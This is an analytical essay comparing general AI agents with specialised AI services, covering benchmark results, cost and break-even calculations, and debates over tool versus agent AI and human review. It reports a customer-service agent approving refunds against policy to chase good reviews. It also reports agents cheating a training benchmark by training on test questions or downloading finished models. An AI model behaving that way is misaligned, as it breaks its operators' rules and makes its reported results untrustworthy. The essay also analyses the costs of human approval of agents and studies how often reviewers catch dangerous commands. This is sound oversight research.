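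The other study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), had practising US physicians compare answers to real questions in their own specialties without knowing which system wrote each answer. The physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

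The choice of questions might explain the reversal. Weaker general models can't explain it, since two of these three were newer than the ones in the NYU study. The second study took its questions from people using OpenEvidence, while the NYU team took its physicians' questions from an enterprise version of ChatGPT. In each study, the questions came from users of the type of product that won. People learn what a product is good at and bring it that sort of question, so both results may be right about their own users. A fairer test would draw questions from users of both products, or from physicians who use neither.

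The NYU researchers typed questions into the clinical tools through a browser but reached the general models through programming interfaces, so hidden instructions or length limits may have affected the scores. In the other study, better prompts might have helped the general models. The clinical tools search medical literature before answering, which probably accounts for some of OpenEvidence's lead on sources and ease of checking. A general model with access to the same literature would be harder to outperform.

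Tests of the underlying models mostly favour the general ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) scored 38 models, and GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. Size may explain much of this lead, because medical models tend to be small. One medical model, MedGemma 27B, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%.

A better control is to compare each medical model with the general model its developers started from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with questions that require critical reading of biomedical papers. Several pairs had similar scores, and in some the general model did better. Only one pair, Qwen3-8B and II-Medical-8B, differed by more than chance could easily explain. Extra medical training, at least as developers have done it for these fairly small models, does not reliably improve medical reasoning.

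Specialised systems did better at entity linking, a more clerical task. Medical records describe the same condition in many ways, and entity linking means matching each phrase to the right entry in a standard catalogue. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general models were less accurate on average than systems built for the task, and made up answers more often. Broad medical knowledge is of limited use here because the system has to know exactly which entries are in the catalogue, and even a plausible answer is wrong if it isn't one of them.

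Orchestration seems to improve performance less in medicine than in programming. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical agent systems were modestly more accurate than the underlying models alone, while processing more than ten times as much text. This may be because a consultation has no equivalent of the programming contest's hidden tests, so an agent can reconsider a diagnosis many times without an outside score to check which version is right.

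### Arguments that specialists must win

Some researchers think, for theoretical reasons, that specialised systems should outperform general ones. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treated the world's work as a set of separate tasks. A single model has to find one group of settings that does well on average across them. If the tasks need different settings, the result is a compromise that is not the best possible for any of them.

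They then worked out how quickly errors fall as the number of training examples, N, grows. For one model that handles all the tasks, the error is roughly proportional to N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. For a system that sends each input to one of K specialists, the error is roughly K × N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the most complex single task. Since d is much smaller than D, the specialists' error falls much faster.

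Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million examples, D is 12 and d is 3. The single model's error is then about 0.32. Ten specialists have an error of 10 × 0.01, or 0.10. Forty specialists have an error of 0.40, which is worse than the single model's, but with enough data their error would be lower too.

Liao and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the tasks divide perfectly and that the router makes almost no mistakes. Ngo objected that many tasks do not divide this way, so the proof assumes the point in dispute. The proof also assumes that the single model takes no advantage of the division, yet a mixture of experts does so within one training process.

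Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, made a broader case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). It is a position paper with no experiments, so its arguments have to be checked against results from elsewhere.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best at every problem. The theorem covers all possible problems, including endless ones with no pattern that anyone would care about. A general agent only has to do well at work that people want done, and such work has much structure in common. When Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected that they were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, they replied that human brains, with limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.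 That is true, but general agents could overtake specialised services without handling the other problems.

Another argument for specialised systems is that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them. That depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose each of ten tasks needs 80 units of capacity for common skills, such as reading and planning, and 2 units of its own. Ten separate specialists need 820 units, while one system that learns the common skills once needs 100. The single system would save no capacity if the tasks had no skills in common. The example illustrates Ngo's point that people use the same faculties for most tasks, and shows why Drexler's claim about sparse links matters so much.

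Tasks can also interfere with one another during training, which researchers call negative transfer. If interference were severe in medicine, medical models should clearly beat the general models they were derived from, but in *CareMedEval dataset* they mostly did not. Interference may be worse between less similar tasks, such as folding proteins and folding laundry, which the paper argues should not be done by the same AI.

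The best example Goldfeder and colleagues give is protein folding. AlphaFold predicted protein structures far more accurately than earlier methods, and its developers designed both the network and the training for that one purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues do not compare it with a general model given the same data and computing power, so the example shows how well a specialised system can perform, but not that a general one could not match it. Anyone choosing a tool to predict protein structures would still have no reason to wait for that comparison.

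Chess is a similar case. Goldfeder and colleagues note that it is no longer very difficult to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo starts from the premise that AIs have met several grand challenges, including chess, with much less generality than people had expected them to need.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson, the observation that methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But they argue that developers may need to know less and less about proteins and still get better results by training a system only on proteins. This seems right, and it explains how AlphaFold can be a success for both end-to-end training and specialisation.

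But they make one large exception: a general system might match the specialists if it develops specialised parts inside itself. They also want AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. A single system that could do this would be much closer to Ngo's general agent than to a collection of fixed services. They mainly argue against expecting one unchanging model to be best at everything.

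### Which tasks favour which kind of system

The amount of knowledge a task combines seems to be the best single guide to which kind of system will do better. General models did well on licensing exams and open-ended health conversations, where one question can involve physiology, drugs and the patient's account. They also do best on tasks consisting of text or code, which make up much of their training. Specialised systems still do better where the task has its own kind of data and a precise measure of success, as with protein structures, or where the answer must come from a fixed list.

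The size of the model matters too. Ficek and colleagues also specialised a small model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Its single-attempt score on the 2025 Olympiad rose about 27 percentage points, from 21.7% to 48.5%, and it overtook NVIDIA's much larger general model. The larger model gained only about 5 points from specialising, but it also received less specialised training, so the gains are not strictly comparable. The difference is still in the direction Shah's account implies. Specialising helps most when the system has to be small, perhaps to run on a phone or a hospital's own computer, and helps less as the general model it starts from gets stronger.

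Orchestration tends to add more on tasks that can be scored automatically. Where a system can check its work against an outside score, as in programming contests, a well-designed loop of attempts and tests can be worth more than specialised training. These tasks favour whoever combines a good loop with a strong model, whether general or specialised.

All these comparisons treat the general model and the specialised system as rivals, but a general agent can use a specialised system as a tool. Suppose a drug company wants to know which of 200 proteins is the best target for a new medicine. An agent could read the literature, send the promising proteins to a structure predictor, compare the results and write a recommendation. It would have done the job even though the predictor is better at predicting structures. A test of whether general agents could overtake specialised services should therefore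 allow the agent to use any specialised tool that a customer could buy, and compare it with the best combination of such tools that works without a general agent in charge.

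## Comparing the cost of one general model with that of many specialised ones

A system that does a task better can still lose customers to one that does it well enough for much less. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested models on classifying political texts. Making 16,425 classifications with OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5 would have cost about $71, while the small GPT-5.4 nano cost about $4. The flagship's average score was 0.660 out of 1, and the small model's was 0.632.

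Many researchers would choose a small general model over a large one because it is cheaper. A specialised system therefore has to compete on price with both.

### What each side pays for

As in Barnett's example, a developer trains a general model once and spreads the cost over all its uses. A customer with a new task only has to write instructions, test the answers and pay for each call. Calls are fairly expensive, because a large model does a lot of computation even when the question is easy.

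The builder of a specialised system has to collect examples, train and test the system, connect it to other software, and repeat much of this when the task changes. All of these costs are for a single task, and spending less may leave the system performing too poorly. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a small model needed about 4,000 labelled examples before its accuracy was reliably within 2 points of that of Jev, a paid model for cheap, repetitive decisions. With fewer examples, the small model would have been poor value even if the labels had been free.

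General models need upkeep as well. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* that providers change their hosted models and retire versions within months, so a hospital that relies on one has to keep rechecking it.

### The break-even

A specialised system with fixed cost F pays for itself after F / (g − s) calls, where g is the price of a call to the general model and s is the price of a call to the specialised one. If F is $200,000, g is $0.05 and s is $0.005, each call saves 4.5 cents and the system breaks even after about 4.4 million calls. A firm that reviews 10,000 contracts a year, with one call per contract, would need about 444 years to break even.

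| Fixed cost | General call | Specialised call | Calls needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0.05 | $0.005 | 4.4 million |
| $200,000 | $0.005 | $0.0005 | 44 million |
| $20,000 | $0.005 | $0.0005 | 4.4 million |
| $2,000 | $0.005 | $0.0005 | 440,000 |

In the second row both prices have fallen tenfold. The specialised call is still ten times cheaper, but it now saves less than half a cent, so it takes ten times as many calls to recover the fixed cost. Falling prices therefore favour general models unless specialised systems also become cheaper to build. Drexler expects them to, because in his model AI automates the development of new services. If the fixed cost falls as fast as the prices, the break-even number of calls stays the same, and if it falls faster, specialised systems become worth building for smaller jobs.

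The formula assumes that the two systems' answers are equally good. If the specialised system makes one extra mistake in every 100 calls and each mistake costs $2, the mistakes add an average of 2 cents to the cost of each call, and the first row's break-even rises to 8 million calls. At $4.50 per mistake, the specialised system never breaks even.

The payback period also depends on how fast prices fall. At 2 million calls a year, the system in the first row saves $90,000 a year and would pay for itself in a little over two years. But if both prices fall tenfold after the first year, the saving drops to $9,000 a year and the remaining $110,000 takes another 12 years to recover, which is longer than most firms would wait.

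### Current prices

Five cents is a realistic price for a call to one of the largest models. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written. A call that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 250 therefore costs 4 cents for reading and 1 cent for writing.

The same call to GPT-6 Luna, a small general model, costs about $0.0006 at the standard rate OpenAI listed in September. Astra costs 80 times as much, and the half-cent specialist in the example costs eight times as much. If Luna did the job well enough, building that specialist would never save money, however many calls were made.

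The tenfold fall in prices is also realistic. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read, three weeks after launching it. By September GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10, so reading text with the cheapest version of OpenAI's latest model cost about a tenth of what it had in early July. The developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the July cut alone "completely changes the landscape" for cheaper models. Prices could rise again if developers are now selling below cost, but a firm planning a specialised system would be unwise to count on a rise.

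Mansuri and colleagues published one of the few break-even calculations for a specialised system that performs about as well as a general one. They had GPT-4o label 2,000 real head-scan reports by type of bleeding, then trained Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller general model, on those labels, a technique called distillation. On 100 reports labelled by radiologists, the small model scored 0.667 without this training and 0.845 with it, compared with 0.850 for GPT-4o.

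The labelling and training cost about $6. Processing each report then cost $0.00016 on the hospital's own hardware, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o, so Mansuri and colleagues put the break-even at about 900 reports a year over three years.

That figure seems much too low for most hospitals. The cost per report assumes that an $8,000 graphics card stays busy for 4,000 hours a year, which is long enough to process 18 million reports. A hospital that bought the card for this job alone would need about 1.1 million reports a year to break even, before paying any staff. GPT-4o is also an expensive model to compare against. At September's prices, GPT-6 Luna would process the same report for about $0.0001, less than the hospital's own model would cost, if its answers were as short as GPT-4o's. Mansuri and colleagues did not test Luna, so it might be less accurate.

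A hospital could still have good reasons to run its own model. Patient records generally cannot leave the institution, and a model on the hospital's own computers doesn't change without warning. A specialised system can be the better choice for these reasons even when it costs more.

Idle hardware is a more general problem for specialised systems. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) put the hardware for running medium-sized and large open models at $15,000 to $240,000. Because most of the cost is the machine itself, a call that costs half a cent when the machine is fully busy costs about 5 cents when it is busy a tenth of the time. The provider of a general model largely avoids this by pooling requests from many customers.

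For small workloads, there is little to save. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) compares a small medical system, which costs $72 a year for 10,000 cases, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs $128. It calls the difference "material", but $56 would barely pay for an hour of a programmer's time.

### Letting AI build the specialised systems

AI is already cutting the fixed cost for some narrow jobs, as Drexler expected. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents millions of unlabelled items and asked for an answer to every one. Each agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and far too few tokens to put every item through a large model, so it had to build something cheaper to run, such as a small trained model or an ordinary program.

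In one task, asking Claude Opus 5 to judge how well products matched shoppers' searches would have cost an estimated $17,273 for 2.62 million search-product pairs. When Opus 5 instead built a cheaper system to do the judging, the reported cost averaged $26, and the system kept about 82% of the quality. At about $0.0066 per direct call, the system recovers its $26 cost after roughly 4,000 calls, or about 0.15% of the 2.62 million pairs.

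The lost quality could easily cancel that saving where mistakes are expensive. Agents were also unreliable at building systems. In 48 of 60 runs, the system they built did clearly worse than the same model answering directly. In 31 of 60, it did worse than a simple recipe in which a cheap general model labels a sample and a script trains a tiny model on the labels. The recipe's performance is fairly encouraging for specialised systems, since it needs no agent.

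Agents can also train small language models, and again they do better when the target is narrow. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, trained Qwen3-4B, a small raw model. The trained model scored 93.5% on writing correctly formatted commands to other software, compared with 84% for the version trained by Qwen's own developers. But averaged over seven tests, it scored 36.5%, below the official version's 44.8%. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which introduced this kind of test, found that some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Checking for this adds to the fixed cost.

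Developers can also specialise a system by adapting the software around the model without changing the model itself. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent study the failures of small models on seven business tasks and rewrite the models' instructions, tools and control loops. The best small-model agent reached 89.7% of a large model's performance at 4% of the cost.

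These results support Drexler on cost. But, as with the fruit importer's predictor, a general model built the specialised models or could have built them. Cheap construction may therefore make customers more dependent on general agents.

### Small models inside agent systems

Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA made the best-known case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They argued that most agents use a language model for a few repetitive jobs, such as sorting requests or filling in a template. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They proposed that firms log their agents' calls to the model, remove private data, group similar calls, and train a small model on each group, typically with 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

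NVIDIA sells hardware for models of every size, so it has an interest in large ones too. But the paper promotes NVIDIA's own small models and its software for running them.

Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could take over about 60% of the calls in an agent system called MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. They based these estimates on their judgement of what each system does, without actually replacing any calls. They also conceded that small specialised models are harder to keep in constant use and need skilled staff, and that it was still unclear whether centralised large models would remain cheaper.

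*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tested the idea in a working home-automation system. The system makes five kinds of model calls, ranging from recognising what a user wants to writing code for a new automation. The researchers ran 46 requests through the system, and a person judged the results. They then excluded three requests that had hit problems unrelated to the choice of model.

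When Claude Sonnet 5 handled every call, 39 of the remaining 43 requests succeeded. When Sonnet handled only planning and code, and small models on a local machine did the rest, 39 also succeeded, and spending on Sonnet was 28% of what it was in the first setup. When small models did everything, 35 succeeded. The comparison leaves out the cost of the local machine, and 43 requests are too few to detect a small difference in quality.

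This is good evidence for routing, which means sending easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. It is much weaker evidence for specialised systems, because the small models were general ones that nobody had retrained for the home. *SpecEvo* (2026) divided work similarly in automated scientific search, using small general models for routine tasks and a large one occasionally. This cut spending by about 50% to 71% compared with most other methods.

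A firm can thus get much of the saving that Belcak and colleagues promised with a small general model. Specialising is worthwhile only if the further saving covers the cost of specialising.

### Hanson's argument from the economics of firms

The calculation so far takes the boundaries between tasks as given. The economist Robin Hanson asked what determines those boundaries in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He read the dispute between Drexler and his critics as one about "lumps", sets of tasks that are much more efficient to do together than separately.

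Economists have long studied the same question about firms, under the name "make versus buy". A firm tends to do something itself if it must coordinate the activity closely with its central decisions, or if it would struggle to write a workable contract with a supplier. Otherwise, Hanson argued, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He pointed out that Marx and Engels expected each industry to come under one monopolist and these monopolists to merge into a few giants, but that most scholars today don't expect this.

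He accused Drexler's critics, including Ngo and Shah, of treating the history of business and software as irrelevant. People have repeatedly overestimated how easy it is to run a huge firm or write a large program without much internal structure. He accepted that machine-learning systems had less visible structure than the systems they replaced, but called it a "vast exaggeration" to conclude that far larger ones would have little such structure.

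The charge is partly fair. Shah did appeal to history, but only to the recent history of vision and language systems, a small sample of all the software people have built. Ngo's point that most tasks use the same faculties is harder to dismiss on Hanson's own terms, because sharing an expensive input is a standard economic reason to combine activities, even when they need no coordination. Translation and contract review, for example, can be done separately, but both need a model that reads well.

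An economy of many specialised firms also need not have many specialised models, because thousands of small companies can rent the same general model, each for its own speciality. Hanson and Ngo could then both be right, he that the economy will not merge into a few giant firms, and Ngo that a few general models will do most of the cognitive work.

The cost of coordination can be worked out in the same way as the break-even point. If a job takes ten calls and each is 4.5 cents cheaper with a specialised system, the total saving is 45 cents. Having a general model check each result and write the next request, at 2 cents each time, reduces the saving to 25 cents. At 4.5 cents each time, there is no saving. Separate systems therefore make sense when the parts of a job are easy to hand over, much as Hanson's argument implies.

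In the home-automation test, mixing models caused no net loss of successful requests, because the software knew in advance which kind of call it was about to make. But Kasnesis and colleagues also found faults that testing the calls one by one could not reveal. For example, some correctly written programs always read zero because a function in the surrounding software returned an empty record. Using one model throughout would not have fixed this, because the fault was in how the parts were connected. Jobs whose parts keep changing, like the essay that Ngo could not see how to divide, would probably be a harder test for a modular system.

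### The patchwork hypothesis

If coordination is cheap, a network of agents could also be general even if none of its members is. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and cite Drexler as a precedent. In their example, one agent takes a request for a financial analysis, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs the calculations. The first agent then writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone.

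One argument for specialised services is that a single frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough, and this demand creates many specialists. How densely these agents are networked depends on the cost of connecting them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets models use outside tools and data, could bring that cost close to zero.

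The weakest step in the argument concerns prices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that if frontier models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still be available for slightly less. But such a small saving may not justify the cost of building a specialised model. At $0.0005 saved per call, it would take 400 million calls to repay $200,000. The network can keep its specialised models only if they are very cheap to build, do something the general model can't, or serve enormous numbers of requests.

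The paper's argument also relied on the limits of single agents at the time, when most models managed software tasks of less than three hours. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can now manage much longer tasks. The paper notes that the agents in a network may all be copies of one model, which would make them easier to coordinate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can direct hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. If the subagents are copies, such a patchwork depends on one general model, as the Navier–Stokes run did.

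Outside specialists' ability to join such networks may depend on who controls access. *The Agentic Economy*, a Microsoft Research paper (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), contrasts an open web, where any customer's agent can deal with any company's agent, with "walled gardens" run by a few large providers. A small firm with an excellent tax service could reach every customer on the open web. In a walled garden, the owner of the general assistant could charge the firm for access or steer customers to the owner's own service.

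### What businesses use

Sellers' decisions give some indirect evidence about what businesses use. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general models in several sizes and advise customers to mix or choose among them. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI suggested using its large model Sol to plan a coding job and the small Luna to carry out the well-specified parts. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work and the more expensive Fable for the hardest technical problems. Axios attributed part of the pressure on prices to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Customers can also retrain most of these models for their own purposes.

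OpenAI charges at least as much for specialised versions of its large models as for the general ones. On its November price list, the legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as the standard model. The life-sciences version of GPT-6 costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, and the cybersecurity version costs twice as much. Specialising a large model may make it more useful, but it saves money on each call only if the model also becomes smaller.

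OpenAI has also closed its fine-tuning service, which let customers train its models on their own examples, to new users. This could mean that most customers now get what they need from instructions alone, or that those who want a specialised model train an open one elsewhere. The two explanations have opposite implications for Drexler's forecast, and the price list doesn't show which is right.

Audio is an exception to the general pattern. OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute for a model that only transcribes speech and $0.05 a minute for one that holds a conversation. To transcribe a million minutes of calls a month, a call centre would pay $4,500 for the first and $50,000 for the second. OpenAI's main product is general models, but it still finds it worthwhile to sell a narrow one for a task that so many customers share.

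## Estimating the demand for AI that acts without human approval

Some customers want an AI system to act for them as well as give good answers at a low price. A traveller whose airline cancels a flight may prefer a system that books a replacement to one that lists the alternatives, even though the system could book the wrong flight. If nearly everyone wanted only advice, developers would have much less reason to build general agents, even very capable ones.

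### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be what he called a tool, working like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. Tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate these steps in nearly all software, so a system able to act could also run as a tool, with no reason to trick anyone. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his later criticism of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, for neglecting this distinction.

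The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not stay content with tools. He argued that agents are worth more, because a person who has to approve every action eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. He also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how much computation to use on a question and which experiment to run next.

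To support the argument about value, he cites "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's argument about learning covers a wide range of choices. One is when to stop a trial, since researchers who analyse results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed trial would need. Another is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network concentrates on the relevant parts of its input, but even a chatbot that only answers questions uses it. Much of the argument therefore shows that a system benefits from making choices while it trains or thinks, which doesn't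 require customers to let the finished product act unchecked. Drexler's separation of learning from competence implies that a developer could train a system by trial and error in a simulated office and sell a copy that only gives advice. Branwen's argument is stronger where a system must learn from the real world, as in a laboratory, because waiting for each approval slows its learning.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool asked for the best plan to achieve almost any goal should notice that its owner has a very useful resource, the AI itself, and recommend turning it into an agent. One commenter objected that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another raised what has turned out to be the more practical worry, asking how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit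 seems like a good idea at the time".

### The proof that an agent can match any tool

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best result available to an agent is at least as good as the best available to a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so its options include everything a tool can do.

This is correct about the best possible agent, but a customer gets an agent that has had to learn when to act. Branwen explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn not to act where acting is unhelpful, and that it looks far enough ahead for its experiments to be worthwhile. Suppose advice alone is worth $100 per job. Acting directly is worth $150 in 99 jobs out of 100 but does $10,000 of damage in the other, so it is worth only $48.50 on average. A fully informed agent would stick to advice. But an agent that has tried acting 50 times has about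 a 60% chance of never having caused the damage, in which case it would wrongly conclude that acting is better.

The proof also assumes that the agent pursues the result the customer wants. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, relaying a CNBC report, describes a customer-service agent that IBM found approving refunds against policy. After such refunds brought good reviews, the agent began to pursue reviews instead of following the policy. Having more options let it do worse by the company's standards. If the agent could only have recommended refunds, an employee could have refused them.

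### How approval limits speed

The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. In Branwen's example of a trading program, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast.

Suppose a ten-hour job includes one hour of human review. If AI does the other nine hours of work 10 times faster, that work takes 0.9 hours and the whole job takes 1.9 hours.

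| AI's speed on the nine hours | Job time with review | Gain over ten hours | Further gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 9.2 times | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 9.9 times | 112 times |

The gain never exceeds 10 while the review stays. The last column matters more for demand because it keeps growing as AI gets faster. If AI is s times faster than a person, dropping the review makes the job a further 1 + s/9 times faster. A firm whose AI is 9 times faster than people can keep its reviewers and take only twice as long as a firm without them. With AI 100 times faster than people, it takes about 12 times as long.

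Running many agents at once does not remove the limit set by human review time. A worker who once spent ten hours on a single job can review ten jobs in that time. Producing more requires more reviewers, shorter reviews or no review.

This argument also applies to specialised systems. A fraud detector that blocks a card payment has to act before the payment goes through, and it can do this without any training in law or chemistry. The demand for speed favours general agents mainly in long jobs with many different steps, where a person would otherwise have to approve each step and pass the result to another system.

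### When a review pays for itself

A $100 review pays for itself if it catches a $10,000 error in more than 1% of jobs. In general, a review pays if p × c × L is greater than r, where p is the share of jobs with an error, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error and r is the cost of the review. For a $100 review, the break-even rate falls to one catch in 10,000 jobs if an error would cost $1 million, and rises to one in two if it would cost $200.

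Better models weaken the case for a review. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the reviewer catches every error, the average saving per job drops from $200 to $50, which is less than the review costs. Delay also weakens the case. If an hour's wait costs the firm $400 in lost business, the review costs $500 in total and has to catch an error in 5% of jobs to break even.

The least certain number is usually c, the reviewer's catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default to approve each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and in each session it replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check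 blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If a $100 review caught only 13.6% of errors, a $10,000 error would have to occur in 7.4% of jobs, rather than 1%, for the review to pay for itself. Human review is even harder to justify after the automated check. The testers stopped six commands that the check had let through, or 0.6% of the total. Even if every job contained a $10,000 error, catching that share would save an average of only $57 per job, less than the $100 cost of the review.

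These figures probably understate how well careful review works. The testers had nothing to lose because they were approving requests in somebody else's test environment, and $100 should buy much closer attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject plans for reasons other than danger, but they evidently read plans more closely. A firm might therefore do better to pay for one careful review of the plan and another of the finished work than for a hundred approvals in between.

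Anthropic, which benefits when customers leave its agents running, made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which method to use, so some of that difference may come from the users or the work.

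### Keeping control without approving every step

Drexler answered the argument about speed in section 24 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, where he distinguishes taking part in a research process from guiding or monitoring it. People who take part may slow the work down, but people can set objectives, assess results and monitor the use of resources without delaying it. He therefore thought basic AI research could run as fast as the technology allowed without giving up the human roles that matter for safety. He didn't extend this to products that act directly on the world, many of which he expected to need extensive human involvement.

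In the ten-hour example, a reviewer who watches the work as it happens no longer adds an hour to it, so the limit of 10 disappears. But the AI then acts without approval. In his reply, Drexler therefore accepts most of what Branwen says about speed, and denies only that people must also hand over the choice of goals.

Section 27 of the report makes a similar distinction between tactics and strategy. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to let AI control missile defences and financial trades, where slow decisions may lose. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for people to choose from. A firm that takes a day to approve a three-month plan loses only about 1% of that time. The plan can also allow for quick reactions, as US nuclear strategy does even though officials revise that strategy over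 years and decades. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

One objection is that firms run by AI chief executives would outcompete the rest. Shah thought that keeping a person in charge need not slow a firm much, because an AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the person would only check that the advice made sense. Ngo replied that this was no different from letting the AI act on its own while a person stands ready to stop it. He compared the AI's position to that of a chief executive today, with people acting as the board of directors. He added that nearly all of a chief executive's work is thinking, so advising on the job is about as hard as doing it. Shah answered that people have considerable control over today's chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term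 goal.

Ngo and Shah can both be right. A board can set a budget and dismiss a chief executive, but it can't judge most of the chief executive's decisions. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice", which would give that leader even less control than a board has. Ngo's comparison also bears on whether general agents could overtake specialised services, because an AI able to advise a chief executive on everything would already need a general agent's breadth and planning ability. Even customers who want only advice therefore create demand for those abilities.

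Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report, tested the reply on a harder case, curing cancer. People would break the task into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare, rather than give an AI the whole task and wait. McCluskey guessed that this would delay a cure by hours or perhaps months, and that most people would accept the delay in return for lower risk. He could not think of a realistic case where delay would create a strong incentive to use a general agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling.

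Drexler's own discussion of cancer research makes the example less worrying. Much of the oversight is part of the task, because law and institutional rules require it for treatment and for experiments on people. If trials take five years and checking the goals adds three months, skipping the checks would shorten the wait for a cure by only about 5%. High-speed trading, which one of McCluskey's readers suggested, is a better example because delay there creates a strong incentive to let AI act alone, but a specialised program can do the trading.

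### What people let agents do

In April 2025, PYMNTS surveyed 60 chief operating officers at large US firms and found that most uses of generative AI still needed employees to guide and correct them. Firms allowed full autonomy only in structured work such as writing code and detecting fraud.

By autumn 2026 many firms had loosened their rules. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and about three in ten would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes another survey, in which more than half of 3,600 managers said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish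 whole processes with no approval.

Many similar firms still hesitate to let AI make larger decisions. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. Most wanted AI to propose the work and people to oversee key decisions. The specialists who run these systems favoured supervision more than their managers did.

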